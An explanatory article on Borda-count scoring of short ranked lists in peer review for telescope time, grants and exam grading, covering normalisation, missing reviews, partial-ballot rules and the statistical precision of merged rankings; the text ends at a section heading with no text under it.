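# Borda scores from short ranked lists: scoring, normalisation and how well the merged order finds the best items

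## How a ranked list becomes a score between 0 and 1

The Borda count merges many rankings into one. Each place in a ranked list earns a fixed number of points, with more for higher places, and the final order follows the totals. The method is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French mathematician and naval engineer, who proposed it for elections in which every voter ranks every candidate. In peer review and in the marking of very large classes, nobody can rank everything, so each person ranks a handful of items and the points are added up across those short lists. Researchers have proposed or tried this for allocating telescope time and research grants, and for grading exam papers in online courses.

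### A file of 113 applications

The telescope version began when Michael Merrifield, an astronomer at the University of Nottingham, was given three weeks to assess 113 applications for observing time at the European Southern Observatory (ESO) as a member of its allocation committee, the OPC. In *Telescope time without tears*, Merrifield and Saari (2009) calculated that spending fifteen minutes reading each application and five scoring it and writing comments would take a full working week, on top of a lecturer's ordinary duties and several days of panel meetings. Even with more time, they argued, nobody can apply a consistent standard across all 113. While putting off the work, Merrifield read about the design of voting and incentive systems, which led him to Donald Saari, who works on the mathematics of voting at the University of California, Irvine. In slides for its users, ESO (2022) later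 described the idea as born "out of frustration after serving in the ESO OPC".

In this scheme, each of N applicants reviews m proposals by other applicants in the same subfield and returns them as a ranked list. Anyone who misses the deadline has their own application disqualified. The reviewing load per submitted proposal is m, regardless of N.

Demand for telescope time has stayed high since Merrifield and Saari counted a rise at ESO from about 500 applications per half-year to more than a thousand within a decade. *ESO Period 117 Proposal Submission Statistics* (ESO, 2025) lists 1,285 valid proposals for the observing year that began in May 2026, about 40% more than in earlier rounds. ESO left the smaller requests, 70% of the total, to review by the applicants themselves. *Cycle 13 Proposal Submission Statistics* (Joint ALMA Observatory, 2026) lists 1,839 proposals for ALMA, the array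 of radio telescopes in Chile, with requests for 8.7 times the hours on offer on the main array. Most proposals fail when demand is this high, so an observatory mainly needs the top of the merged ranking to be reliable.

### Borda's rule for complete rankings

Suppose first that every rater ranks all N items. The item in place j earns N−j points, one for each item ranked below it, so first place earns N−1 points and last place earns 0. An item's total across all raters is the number of pairwise contests it wins.

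Borda gave 1 point for last place, 2 for the next and so on. Starting at 1 instead of 0 raises every total by the same amount, so the order stays the same. He justified the equal spacing in *On elections by ballot* by arguing that a voter who ranks B between A and C has given no reason to place B nearer to one than to the other. So if last place represents a merit of a, the next place represents a + b and the one above it a + 2b, with the same step b between all places and for all voters. This is an argument from ignorance, and every later use of the rule relies on it. For example, a reviewer who found one proposal brilliant and two barely adequate submits the same kind of list as a reviewer who found all three nearly equal.

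Borda's worked example has 21 voters and three candidates. One voter ranks them A, B, C; seven rank them A, C, B; seven rank them B, C, A; and six rank them C, B, A.

| Candidate | First places | Points at 3, 2, 1 | Points at 2, 1, 0 (pairwise wins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 37 | 16 |
| B | 7 | 42 | 21 |
| C | 6 | 47 | 26 |

A wins if only first places count, although 13 of the 21 voters put A last. Borda's points reverse the order. The last two columns differ by 21 in every row, one point for each voter, and Borda proved that places and pairwise votes always agree in this way. He preferred the ranked ballot because separate votes on every pair become unmanageable as the number of candidates grows. A hundred items make 4,950 pairs, and a single ranking of seven items orders 21 of them.

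The rule is usually dated to 1781 because the French Academy of Sciences printed Borda's memoir in its volume for that year. Barnett (2020) writes in *The French Connection* that Borda read the memoir to the Academy in July 1784, and that Condorcet, the Academy's secretary, who had his own book on voting forthcoming, had it included in the 1781 volume, which was still in preparation.

### Short lists and the division by m(m−1)

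When each rater ranks only m of the N items, an item gets one point for each item ranked below it in that list, so first place gets m−1 points and last place gets 0. The list gives no information about the other N−m items.

The peer-review schemes also restrict who ranks what. In a regular assignment, every rater ranks m items, every item goes to m raters, and nobody ranks their own. Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris (2016), in *How effective can simple ordinal peer grading be?*, build such an assignment in m rounds. In each round, every paper goes to exactly one student, and every student gets one paper at random that is neither their own nor already in their bundle. When the US National Science Foundation (NSF) tried the method on grant proposals, it also required that the group not split into subgroups with separate reviewers, because no list would then connect items in different subgroups.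 A random draw will usually meet this requirement anyway.

Under a regular assignment, each item receives m scores, each between 0 and m−1, so dividing its total by m(m−1) gives a score between 0 and 1. Merrifield and Saari call this the modified Borda count, as do Naghizadeh and Liu (2013) in *Incentives, Quality, and Risks*, their study of the NSF scheme. "Normalised Borda score" is clearer because in writing on elections "modified Borda count" usually means a different rule, for ballots on which voters choose how many candidates to rank.

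Suppose a proposal's seven reviewers, in a round with m = 7, place it 1st, 2nd, 2nd, 3rd, 1st, 4th and 2nd. It earns 6, 5, 5, 4, 6, 3 and 5 points, 34 in all. The maximum is 7 × 6 = 42, so its normalised score is 34/42, or 0.81.

The score is the share of its pairwise comparisons that an item wins. The proposal was compared with six others in each of seven lists, and it won 34 of those 42 comparisons. *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods for the partial label ranking problem* (2025) defines the Borda score similarly for complete data, as the average probability that an item is preferred to another item picked at random. It then drops the constant in front of the sum, since dividing every total by the same number doesn't change the order. Likewise, when every item has m reviews in lists of m, dividing by m(m−1) only makes the scores easier to read. When list lengths or numbers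 of reviews are unequal, the division can change the order.

With short lists, a proposal is compared only with the items that happened to share a list with it, whereas a complete ranking compares every proposal with all the others. Two proposals can therefore both score 0.81 against quite different opponents, and the score alone doesn't show which proposal faced the stronger ones.

A normalised score such as 0.81 measures an item's quality only relative to the others in its group. Each list of m items distributes (m−1) + (m−2) + … + 0 = m(m−1)/2 points whatever the reviewer thinks of them, so the average normalised score is exactly 0.5 in any group, whether the proposals are superb or feeble. The scores therefore can't be used to decide how to merge the lists of different subfields, and Merrifield and Saari left that step to a conventional committee or to a fixed share for each subfield.

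The scale is also coarse. If no list contains ties, m = 7 allows 43 different totals. With m = 2, a hundred items must share three possible scores (0, 0.5 and 1). Caragiannis and colleagues order items with equal totals at random.

### The same number from the mean rank

Many review systems never mention Borda. They collect ranks, average them, and sort the items by the average. If all the lists have the same length this is the same procedure. An item in place j earns m−j points; if its mean place is r, it earns m−r points per list on average, and as a share of the possible m−1 points that comes to

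(m − r) / (m − 1).

The seven places in the example add up to 15, so r is 15/7, or 2.14, and (7 − 2.14)/6 is again 0.81. The formula also works for a single list. *The Art of Calling the Winner by Asking Just Enough Questions* (2026) scores each place on a ballot as (m−j)/(m−1) and then adds up the scores across ballots. Caragiannis and colleagues, who award m points for first place and 1 for last, write an item's total as m² + m minus the sum of its ranks, which shows that points and ranks are equivalent. This equivalence fails when lists differ in length, because third place out of ten is a better result than third place out of three.

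A mean hides the spread of the ranks. Caragiannis and colleagues compare two exam papers, each ranked by six students in bundles of six. One paper has places 1, 1, 1, 2, 5 and 6, and the other has 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3. Their normalised scores are 0.67 and 0.70, so the second paper finishes ahead. But it could just as well be that the first paper is excellent and two of its graders were careless, while the second is only a little above average. Which reading is right depends on how the graders make mistakes, and no formula based only on the sum of the ranks can take that into account.

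The same scoring can handle ties within a list. NSF's 2013 *Information to Principal Investigators* discouraged reviewers from declaring ties, but said that tied items should share equally the points for the places they occupy. If a reviewer of seven proposals ties the second and third, the first earns 6 points, the tied pair 4.5 each, and the next 3. The reviewer still hands out 21 points, so tying doesn't give a reviewer more influence. Counting pairwise wins gives the same 4.5 if a tie counts as half a win, because each tied proposal beats the four below it and draws with one other. The mean-rank formula also works if both proposals are ranked 2.5.

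### Assigned lists and lists of favourites

A short ranking of assigned items differs from an election ballot on which a voter ranks only a few favourites, and confusing the two leads to wrong scores. Caragiannis, Krimpas and Voudouris (2014) distinguish them in *Aggregating partial rankings with applications to peer grading in massive online open courses*. On a ballot of favourites, the voter prefers every named candidate to every unnamed one, so a voter who names seven out of a hundred has placed the seventh above 93 others. A reviewer who ranks an assigned proposal seventh out of seven has placed it below six others and above none. If the other six were strong, that proposal may still be one of the best in the whole group.

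Ballots of favourites also raise a problem that assigned lists avoid, because voters choose how many candidates to list. In *The original Borda count and partial voting*, Emerson (2013) points out that if a first preference earns the full n or n−1 points however many preferences the voter lists, the voter does best to name only one candidate. If everyone does so, the count becomes the first-past-the-post vote that Borda set out to replace. *The Borda class* (2021) compares several extensions of Borda's rule to such ballots by the formal properties they satisfy. In peer review, the organiser fixes the length and contents of the list, so reviewers have no such choice and the results for ballots of favourites do not carry over.

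### A true order, and two ways to measure closeness to it

Judging how well the merged order does requires something to compare it with. Researchers assume that every item has an intrinsic merit, meaning a place in a true order, which raters see with or without error. Naghizadeh and Liu index proposals by merit and add in brackets that it is "assumed to exist". Caragiannis and colleagues concede in their 2016 paper that the true ranking is "mostly a modelling assumption".

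Merrifield and Saari doubted that proposals have a single order of scientific merit, calling such a list "at best an over-simplification and at worst a complete fantasy". Within a subfield, they saw no objective way to weigh a speculative project that might transform the subject against a safe one that will add a little to it. They saw no rational basis for comparing proposals from different subfields, such as quasars and planets around other stars. They therefore told reviewers to rank proposals as the community would, setting aside personal preference. This makes consensus the target instead of merit, and the two can differ, most obviously for unconventional work. Their simulation still starts from a fixed true order of 100 applications, because error cannot be measured without one.

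How well the assumption of a correct order holds depends on the material. For a field experiment with students of a spring 2015 course, described in their 2016 paper, Caragiannis and colleagues prepared answers to three exam questions, ranging from excellent to completely wrong or blank, and combined them into 1,536 imaginary papers. They chose bundles of papers so that, within each bundle, a paper with a better answer to one question never had a worse answer to another. Each bundle therefore had a correct order regardless of how the questions were weighted. Real grant proposals can't be constructed this way, so a recovery rate measured against a known order applies to them only to the extent that their merits form an order.

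Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *On Top-k Selection from m-wise Partial Rankings via Borda Counting*, accept that the "true" ranking may be ambiguous and define it as the order of the items' expected Borda scores when every possible group of m items is equally likely to be ranked. If the rankings come from the Plackett–Luce model, in which each item has a hidden weight and heavier items tend to finish higher, this order matches the order of the weights. Outside such models, the definition only compares the Borda count with its own long-run average, so the only error it can reveal is from having too few lists, and a bias shared by all the raters would count as part of the true ranking.

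When the true order is known, the two most common measures are pair recovery and top-T accuracy. Pair recovery is the share of all N(N−1)/2 pairs of items that the merged order puts the right way round. A random order scores 0.5 on average, so 0.6 is poor. Top-T accuracy is the share of the true best T items that are among the T selected. A random order scores T/N on average, so a given score means more when T is small relative to N. *The Surprising Effectiveness of SP Voting with Partial Preferences* (2024) uses both, under the names pairwise hit rate and top-t hit rate.

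Pair recovery and top-4 accuracy can differ widely. Suppose there are 25 proposals and enough money to fund four. If the merged order is perfect except that the fourth and fifth proposals are swapped, 299 of the 300 pairs are right and pair recovery is 0.997, but top-4 accuracy is 0.75 because one applicant who should have received a grant did not. If the first four are instead in the correct order and the other 21 are exactly reversed, pair recovery falls to 0.30, which is worse than chance, but top-4 accuracy is 1 because the right four applicants still receive grants.

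For large classes, Caragiannis and colleagues suggest compromises such as ignoring pairs within 5% of each other in the true ranking, or counting only pairs in which at least one paper belongs to the true top 20%. Chen and colleagues use a stricter standard in their main theorems, where a selection with a single wrong item counts as a failure.

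## Normalising when lists or numbers of reviews are unequal

Dividing by m(m−1) is harmless in a regular assignment, because every item could have earned that many points. A review round can easily become irregular if a reviewer fails to return a list or leaves out a proposal because of a conflict of interest, or if the organiser asks for extra opinions on a disputed case.

Suppose a proposal in a round with m = 7 earns 5 points per list on average. Seven reviews give it 35 points out of a possible 42, a score of 0.83. If one reviewer drops out and its total falls to 30, dividing by 42 lowers the score to 0.71, even though its average is still 5 points per list. Dividing by 36, the maximum for six reviews, restores the 0.83. The organiser has to choose between the two methods, because a fixed divisor keeps the items in order of their raw totals, while dividing by each item's own maximum can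 change that order.

### Raw totals and points for appearing

Every place in a list earns at least 0 points, so an extra review can never lower an item's score under raw totals. In lists of m = 7 items, an average item earns about 3 points per list. With eight reviews it totals about 24 points, the same as an item that comes third in all six of its lists.

Conflicts of interest can distort the merged order in a similar way. *Examination of the scientific review process* (2015) recommends that a reviewer with conflicts over C of the N proposals rank the other N−C, giving N−C−1 points to first place and 0 to last. Suppose six reviewers are given ten proposals, and five of them rank x first and y second. That gives x 45 points and y 40. The sixth reviewer has a conflict over x, ranks the other nine and puts y first, for 8 points. This puts y ahead by 48 to 45, though all five reviewers who compared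 the two preferred x. Dividing each total by the points available to that proposal gives x 45/45 and y 48/53, so x leads again.

Awarding m points for first place and 1 for last, instead of m−1 and 0, doesn't change the merged order when rankings are complete, but otherwise makes this bias worse. An item gets one extra point for each list it appears in, even if it comes last in all of them.

Adding up points can misrank items that appear in different numbers of lists. In a small example from *Stochastic Rank Aggregation* (Niu, Lan and colleagues, 2013), three raters submit the lists a over b, b over c, and c over d, and the true order is a, b, c, d. With 1 point for first place and 0 for second, a, b and c tie on one point each, although a is never ranked below another item and b and c each are once. With 2 points and 1, b and c have 3 points, a has 2 and d has 1, so the best item comes third.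 The paper's own formula, N minus the position, widens the gap. It gives 3 points for first place and 2 for second, so b and c have 5 points and a has 3. Niu and colleagues describe this as ranking by mean position, but the mean positions are 1 for a, 1.5 for b and c, and 2 for d, which would put a first.

The experiments merged search-engine rankings, with an average of 21 to 25 rankings per query. In most comparisons, methods that start from pairwise preferences or from a probability model of rankings beat Borda's method. If the Borda baseline followed the printed formula, this result is evidence against adding up points that items get for appearing in a list, and much weaker evidence against Borda scoring in general.

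### Averaging over an item's reviews

The obvious fix is to score each list separately from 0 to 1, as (m − rank)/(m − 1), where m is the list's length. Each item's scores are then averaged over the lists that include it, so missing reviews don't count. In the three-list example, *a* scores 1, *b* and *c* score 0.5, and *d* scores 0.

When lists differ in length, averaging an item's per-list scores and pooling its comparisons across lists can give different results. Suppose item A comes first of three and last of ten, while item B comes last of three and first of ten. Averaging the per-list scores gives both 0.5. Pooling the comparisons gives A 2 wins out of 11, or 0.18, and B 9 out of 11, or 0.82. Pooling seems better if raters are equally careful, since beating nine items is stronger evidence than beating two. Equal weight per list makes more sense if raters with long lists order them carelessly.

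Neither kind of average accounts for how much evidence it is based on. Suppose six raters each compare two items. Two rank p above q, two rank p above r, one ranks q above p, and one ranks s above r. Then p has won four of its five comparisons and scores 0.8. Item s scores 1 because it won its only comparison, against r, which lost all of its own. The average puts s first, even though p beat r twice.

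An item with few reviews can easily get a perfect score by chance. If merit played no part, an item reviewed once, in a list of seven, would have a 1 in 7 chance of scoring 1. An item reviewed seven times, in lists of the same length, would have a 1 in 823,543 chance. Items with few reviews therefore cluster at both ends of the order, and an observatory or funder cares most about the top.

Merging two groups of raters can also reverse the order of two items' averages. Suppose that in one group u wins its only comparison and v wins nine out of ten, and in the other group u wins six out of ten and v wins one out of two. The average of u is higher in both groups, but over all the raters v has the higher average, with 10 wins out of 12 (0.83) to u's 7 out of 11 (0.64). Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and it can arise whenever the numbers of comparisons are unequal.

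### Pulling thin evidence towards 0.5

A score based on one review deserves less trust than one based on seven, and one way to allow for this is to move it closer to the neutral value of 0.5. Alexander and Mortveit (2026), in *A Mathematical Optimization Approach for Expert-Informed Bayesian Best Subset Selection*, do so for a different purpose. Their experts rank the candidate variables for a statistical model, some of them ranking only a few, and the merged score serves as the prior probability that a variable belongs in the model. They use the formula

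score = w × average + (1 − w) × 0.5,

where the average is the mean per-list score and w is the share of all raters who ranked the item. In other words, every rater who did not rank the item counts as a vote of 0.5. They exclude raters who rank only one item, because such a list compares nothing.

In the six-rater example, five of the six ranked p, so p gets 5/6 × 0.8 + 1/6 × 0.5 = 0.75. Only one ranked s, whose score falls from 1 to 0.58. The order is now p, s, q, r. Alexander and Mortveit have not yet published any tests of the method, so only reasoning supports these weights so far.

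The formula needs a small change to give readable scores in peer review. With 100 raters and seven reviews per proposal, w is 0.07 and every score lies between 0.465 and 0.535. An organiser who planned m reviews per item can instead count only the missing ones as 0.5 and divide the total by m. This gives the same order on a wider scale, because both versions rank items by the sum of (review score − 0.5) over each item's reviews. The proposal with six reviews and an average of 0.833 then scores (6 × 0.833 + 0.5)/7, or 0.79.

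That sum grows with the number of reviews, so some of the bias in raw totals returns. For example, ten reviews averaging 0.6 give a surplus of 1.0, while three reviews averaging 0.8 give only 0.9, so the item with the lower average ranks higher. More reviews still help items above the middle of the order but hurt those below it, which at least stops weak items from climbing by appearing often.

A gentler correction adds the same number c of imaginary reviews, each worth 0.5, to every item before averaging. With c = 0 this is the plain average, and as c grows the order approaches the one given by Alexander and Mortveit's method. Two imaginary reviews are enough to put p ahead of s, by 0.71 to 0.67, and they leave the item with three reviews averaging 0.8 well ahead of the one with ten averaging 0.6. The right c is larger when raters disagree a lot about the same item and smaller when the items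 differ widely. An organiser could estimate c from past rounds.

### The partial Borda count

Cullinan, Hsiao and Polett (2014), in *A Borda count for partially ordered ballots*, start from a more general problem. They let voters submit any partial order, in which some pairs have an order and others do not. Koffi (2015), in *Exploring a Generalized Partial Borda Count Voting System*, restates their rule. On each ballot an item receives

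2 × (number of items below it) + (number of items not comparable with it).

You get the same scores by starting every item with N−1 points, then transferring one point from it to each item that the ballot places above it. The points on a ballot therefore always add up to N(N−1), however many items the voter has ranked.

On a short list of m items, the item at rank j has m−j items below it and N−m items with which it is not comparable, so it gets 2(m−j) + N−m = N+m−2j points. An item outside the list is not comparable with any of the other N−1 and gets N−1 points, exactly halfway between the least and the most that any item can receive. The listed item differs from it by

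(N + m − 2j) − (N − 1) = m + 1 − 2j = (m − j) − (j − 1),

which is the number of items it beat minus the number it lost to. Everything else is the same for all items. So on short lists the partial Borda count ranks items by wins minus losses, and nobody needs to compute the points for the unranked ones.

When all lists have the same length, Alexander and Mortveit's weights give the same order as the partial Borda count, because a per-list score minus 0.5 equals wins minus losses, divided by 2(m−1). When lengths differ, the two orders can differ. The partial Borda count gives first place nine net wins in a list of ten and two in a list of three, whereas Alexander and Mortveit give both first places the same weight.

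| Rule | a over b, b over c, c over d | The six lists on p, q, r and s |
|---|---|---|
| Raw totals, m−1 to 0 | a, b, c 1; d 0 | p 4; q, s 1; r 0 |
| Raw totals, m to 1 | b, c 3; a 2; d 1 | p 9; q 4; r 3; s 2 |
| Average per-list score | a 1; b, c 0.5; d 0 | s 1; p 0.8; q 0.33; r 0 |
| Average pulled towards 0.5 | a 0.67; b, c 0.5; d 0.33 | p 0.75; s 0.58; q 0.42; r 0.25 |
| Partial Borda count | a 10; b, c 9; d 8 | p 21; s 19; q 17; r 15 |
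| Wins minus losses | a +1; b, c 0; d −1 | p +3; s +1; q −1; r −3 |

When points run from m to 1, r finishes above s, even though r lost all three of its comparisons, including the one with s. All the rules tie b and c, even though a rater ranked b above c, because none of them accounts for the strength of the opponents.

The factor of 2 in the partial Borda count makes a win and a loss cancel. Suppose an item gets α points for each item below it and β for each item with which it is not comparable. Relative to an unranked item, a review then changes its score by (α−β) × wins − β × losses, so a win and a loss cancel only when α = 2β. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 gives raw totals, under which a loss subtracts nothing. Koffi tried α = 3 and β = 1, under which a win adds twice as much as a loss subtracts, so an item gains from a review that gives it as many wins as losses.

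Cullinan and colleagues proved that theirs is the only rule for such ballots with all four of the following properties. First, it treats all items alike. Second, when there is only one voter, it never elects an item that the voter placed below another. Third, if two groups of voters share some winners, exactly those items win when the groups merge. Fourth, if for every pair as many voters prefer one item as prefer the other, all items tie. Raw totals lack the fourth property. If one rater puts a over b and another puts b over a, a and b each get one point and an unreviewed c gets none, although no one ranked anything above c. Plain averages lack the third property, as the example of u and v shows.

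These are good reasons to prefer wins minus losses as a voting rule, where each comparison counts as a vote, but they don't prove that it gives the best estimate of merit. Someone deciding whether a proposal with three excellent reviews is better than one with ten fairly good ones may reasonably choose a rule that lacks the property on merging groups.

Another option is to normalise by pairs. *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods* (Wang, Alfaro and Bengs, 2025) defines an item's Borda score as its average probability of beating each other item. If pairs that nobody has compared count as 0.5, the three-list example again gives 0.67, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.33. This method differs from wins minus losses only when the same two items are compared more than once, because it counts the repeated comparisons together as a single pair. Such repeats are rare when there are many proposals and the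 lists are short. In experiments on predicting rankings of class labels from incomplete data, Wang and colleagues found that scoring rules of this kind beat the leading existing method, while probability models did poorly. Niu and colleagues found nearly the reverse for search results. The treatment of missing items may be part of the reason, though the tasks also differ in other ways.

### Ballots that name only favourites

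When voters list only their favourites, they like the unlisted options less than the listed ones, and giving the unlisted options a neutral score would discard that information. In *The Borda class*, Terzopoulou and Endriss compare three rules for a voter who ranks k of N options. All three give the ranked options N−1, N−2, down to N−k points. The pessimistic rule gives each unranked option 0. The optimistic rule gives each one N−k−1, the score for the next place. The averaged rule gives each one the mean of the remaining scores, (N−k−1)/2.

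They identify each rule by one property that no other rule with this equal spacing has:

- Under the pessimistic rule, an unranked option's chances don't depend on how many others are unranked with it.
- Under the optimistic rule, a voter who adds one more option at the end of the ranking can't change which of the options above it win.
- Under the averaged rule, all options tie if every pair of them splits the voters evenly.

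The averaged rule is provably the same as counting wins minus losses. Assigned lists and ballots of favourites can therefore use one formula, as long as the organiser is clear about which comparisons the rater has made. Suppose a rater ranks seven options out of a hundred. The seventh option scores −6 on an assigned list, because it loses to the six above it. On a ballot of favourites it also beats the 93 unlisted options, so it scores +87. Each unlisted option scores 0 with an assigned list and −7 with a ballot of favourites.

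Terzopoulou and Endriss also mention a rule that gives unranked options the same points as the last ranked one. They consider it better suited to options that the voter has not compared with the others. On an assigned list, this amounts to raw totals, because the item at rank j scores m−j points more than the unranked items. The rule therefore favours items with many reviews.

Emerson instead bases the points on how many options a voter ranks. If a voter ranks k options, the first gets k points, the second gets k − 1, and so on down to 1 for the last. Unranked options get 0. With five options, a complete ballot gives 15 points in total, a ballot that ranks three gives 6, and a ballot that ranks one gives 1. Starting at 1 makes sense here because voters choose which options to rank, unlike on an assigned list, where the organiser's draw determines which items appear.

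An example from *The Borda class* shows how much the choice can affect the result. Four voters name only a. Five others rank all four options and put a last. Two of them rank b > c > d > a, and the other three rank c > d > b > a, d > b > c > a and d > c > b > a.

| Rule | Points for each unranked option | a | b, c and d, each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | 0 | 12 | 10 |
| Averaged | 1 | 12 | 14 |
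| Optimistic | 2 | 12 | 18 |
| Emerson | 0 | 9 | 15 |

Only the pessimistic rule elects option a, which a majority of the voters put last. Under this rule, four voters give their favourite 3 points and every other option nothing, while the other five spread their points over several options.

Under Emerson's rule a voter gains nothing by stopping early. Ranking one more option gives it 1 point and adds 1 to every option above it, so the favourite keeps its lead over that option and increases its lead over those still unranked. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, recounted 421 American elections and looked for cases in which some voters could have made a preferred candidate win by ranking fewer options. They found such cases in 46.6% of the elections when first place earned N points and unranked options 0, in 22.3% when unranked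 options received a shared average, and in none under Emerson's rule. But removing some losing candidates would have changed the winner in 9.6% of elections under Emerson's rule, against 3.3% to 5.1% under the other rules tested.

The 46.6% comes from a scale that starts at 1, and in races with two candidates that starting point alone can decide the result. In a 2018 council race in San Leandro, California, 11,902 voters put Aguilar first and 11,358 put Thomas first. On this scale, a voter who ranked both gives 2 points to the first choice and 1 to the second, while a voter who named only one gives that candidate 2 and the other 0. Thomas had more single-name ballots, and rescoring the ballots this way makes him the winner by 30,286 to 30,226. On the pessimistic scale, every ballot gives the first choice 1 point and the other candidate 0, whether or not it names both, so Aguilar wins.

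Emerson warned that results may vary considerably when some ballots are partial. Fox and Bruyns tried five rules on the American data, including two that also changed the spacing of the points, and all five elected the same candidate in 384 of the 421 races. That is reassuring for single-winner elections with mostly short lists of candidates, but less so for choosing the top twenty proposals out of a hundred, where many items lie close to the cut-off. The voters filled in these ballots for instant-runoff voting, and might have ranked more or fewer candidates under Borda's method.

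One of the 37 races without agreement was for an Alaska state house seat in 2022. Vance had 52% of the first-place votes, and 3,907 of her 4,960 supporters ranked nobody else. She won when unranked candidates got 0 points. The shared average gave her rival Flora 1.5 points from each of those 3,907 ballots, and Flora won by 92.5 points. Flora also won under Emerson's rule, which gave Vance only 1 point instead of 3 from each of those ballots.

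The name "modified Borda count" refers to different rules in different papers, so anyone reusing a published result has to check the formula. Fox and Bruyns use it for Emerson's rule, and Merrifield and Saari use it for the normalised score in peer review. In *Examination of the scientific review process*, it means leaving out proposals with conflicts of interest. *Approximating Voting Rules from Truncated Ballots* (2020) applies it to a rule that gives unranked options nothing, and Terzopoulou and Endriss note that Caragiannis and colleagues used "modified Borda" for the optimistic rule.

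### Choosing by the reason for the gap

If a few reviewers miss the deadline and most proposals have six or seven reviews, it is enough to divide each proposal's score by the maximum it could have received. Six reviews are nearly as informative as seven, so proposals with six are only slightly more likely to rank high by luck. The same method works for a few reviews missing because of conflicts of interest. These are unrelated to a proposal's merit and should never count as zeros. If list lengths also vary, pooling the comparisons is usually better than averaging the per-list scores.

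When the numbers of reviews differ more widely, scores need a correction towards 0.5. This happens when raters choose what to review, or when an organiser sends disputed items out again and some end up with two reviews and others with twelve. An organiser who wants to estimate merit can add a few imaginary neutral reviews to each item. One who wants every comparison to count equally can use wins minus losses, but a good item with many reviews will then beat an equally good one with few.

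The hardest case is a rater who was supposed to rank seven items and returns only five. If the other two were outside the rater's expertise, they were not compared with anything, and the list should be treated as a list of five. If the rater left them out because they were too weak, they rank below the other five and should share the points for the last two places, 0.5 each. The list looks the same either way, so the form needs a box for "could not judge".

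When voters choose how many options to rank, Emerson's rule suits an organiser who wants long rankings and is willing to give short ballots less weight. The averaged rule gives every ballot the same total, which is fairer to a voter who knows only three of the dozens of options.

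## Probability: the score an item of given merit can expect

Even if every item has m reviews and every rater ranks accurately, the merged order can be wrong because some items meet tougher opponents than others. To measure this error, we number the items from 1 (worst) to N (best) and assume that the organiser assigns them at random and every rater ranks their list correctly. An item then earns one point each time it shares a list with a worse item, so its score depends only on the opponents it draws.

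### The expected score is the percentile

Take one list that contains item i. The other m−1 places go to a random selection from the remaining N−1 items, of which i−1 are worse than i and N−i are better. The chance that i beats exactly k of its opponents is therefore

C(i−1, k) × C(N−i, m−1−k) / C(N−1, m−1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. This is the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. Naghizadeh and Liu write the same probability as C(m−1, k) × C(N−m, i−k−1) / C(N−1, i−1). You get their version by fixing the list first and then asking which i−1 of the other items are the worse ones.

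The plan for the NSF trial was groups of 25 to 40 proposals, with seven reviews each. With N = 25 and m = 7, item 22 comes first in 40% of its lists, second in 45%, third in 13% and fourth in 1%. It cannot come lower than fourth because only three items are better.

The average is easier to find than the full distribution. Each opponent is equally likely to be any of the other N−1 items, so it is worse than i with probability (i−1)/(N−1). Item i has m−1 opponents in each of m lists, and dividing its expected points by m(m−1) leaves

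expected normalised score = q = (i−1)/(N−1).

On average, an item's score equals its percentile, the share of the other items that are worse than it. Item 22 has an expected score of 21/24, or 0.875. The expected scores of neighbouring items differ by 1/24, or 0.042, which is 1.75 points out of 42.

This result doesn't depend on list length. An item has the same expected score in lists of two as in lists of seven, so short lists don't favour strong or weak items, though they do make the scores less precise.

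### How far scores stray from the percentile

A reviewer never gets the same proposal twice in one list, so an item's opponents are drawn without replacement. If they were drawn with replacement, the number the item beats in one list would follow a binomial distribution with variance (m−1)q(1−q). *On the Theoretical Foundation of Model Comparison and Evaluation for Recommender System* (2024) uses this binomial form for a similar problem, in which testers rank an item against a random sample of a catalogue instead of the whole. Drawing without replacement multiplies this variance by (N−m)/(N−2), which is 0.78 for lists of seven from 25 items and 0.95 for lists of seven from 100. *hyperFA*IR* (2025), a study of fairness in rankings, notes that drawing with and without replacement gives very similar distributions when the sample is a small share of the whole.

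Now treat an item's m lists as independent draws. Their variances add up to m(m−1)q(1−q)(N−m)/(N−2). Dividing the points by m(m−1) divides the variance by the square of that number, so

variance of the normalised score = q(1−q)(N−m) / [m(m−1)(N−2)].

With N = 25 and m = 7, the standard deviation of the score is 0.068 for item 13, in the middle, and 0.045 for item 22. Both are larger than the difference of 0.042 between the expected scores of neighbouring items. Items 22 and 23 have expected scores of 0.875 and 0.917. If their scores are independent and roughly normal, item 22, the worse of the two, finishes ahead about 24% of the time.

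| List length m | Standard deviation, item 13 | Standard deviation, item 22 | Chance that item 22 finishes ahead of item 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.132 | 40% |
| 5 | 0.104 | 0.069 | 32% |
| 7 | 0.068 | 0.045 | 24% |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.028 | 13% |

In a large group, the standard deviation falls about as 1/m, faster than the square-root rate usual for averages. A larger m gives each item more reviews and each review more comparisons, so doubling m roughly quadruples the comparisons and halves the standard deviation, while each rater reads only twice as much. The gain is larger in a small group like this one, because longer lists also cover more of the possible opponents.

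Group size has little effect on the precision of a score, but the same error in a score covers more places in a larger group. With lists of seven, the score of an item in the middle of the ranking has a standard deviation of 0.068 among 25 items, 0.075 among 100 and 0.077 among 1,000, or about 1.6, 7 and 77 places. In a large class, seven reviews are therefore enough to tell roughly which tenth of the ranking a paper belongs to, but not whether it came 480th or 520th.

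### Why the top and bottom are the most reliable

The factor q(1−q) is largest in the middle of the order and zero at both ends. Item N wins every comparison, so it always scores 1, and item 1 always scores 0. An item just below the top can lose points only to the few items above it. For an item in the middle, each opponent is as likely to be better as worse.

Merrifield and Saari saw this pattern in their simulation with 100 applications, in which referees could not tell apart applications within ten places of each other. They attributed the smaller scatter at the extremes to the referees' uncertainty, which becomes one-sided there because the best application can only be ranked too low. That may contribute, but the variance formula gives the same pattern even for referees who make no mistakes, so the random draw of applications is enough to produce it.

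They also pointed out that when an observatory can accept only a small share of its applications, almost all the successful ones come from the part of the order where scores are most precise. This benefit depends on where the cut-off falls. With 25 proposals and money for four, the cut-off lies between items 22 and 21, and the independent-scores calculation gives a 27% chance that these two are reversed. With money for twelve, it lies between items 14 and 13, and the chance is 33%. Even the best item may not take first place alone, since another item can tie with it at the maximum score.

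### Unequal opponents

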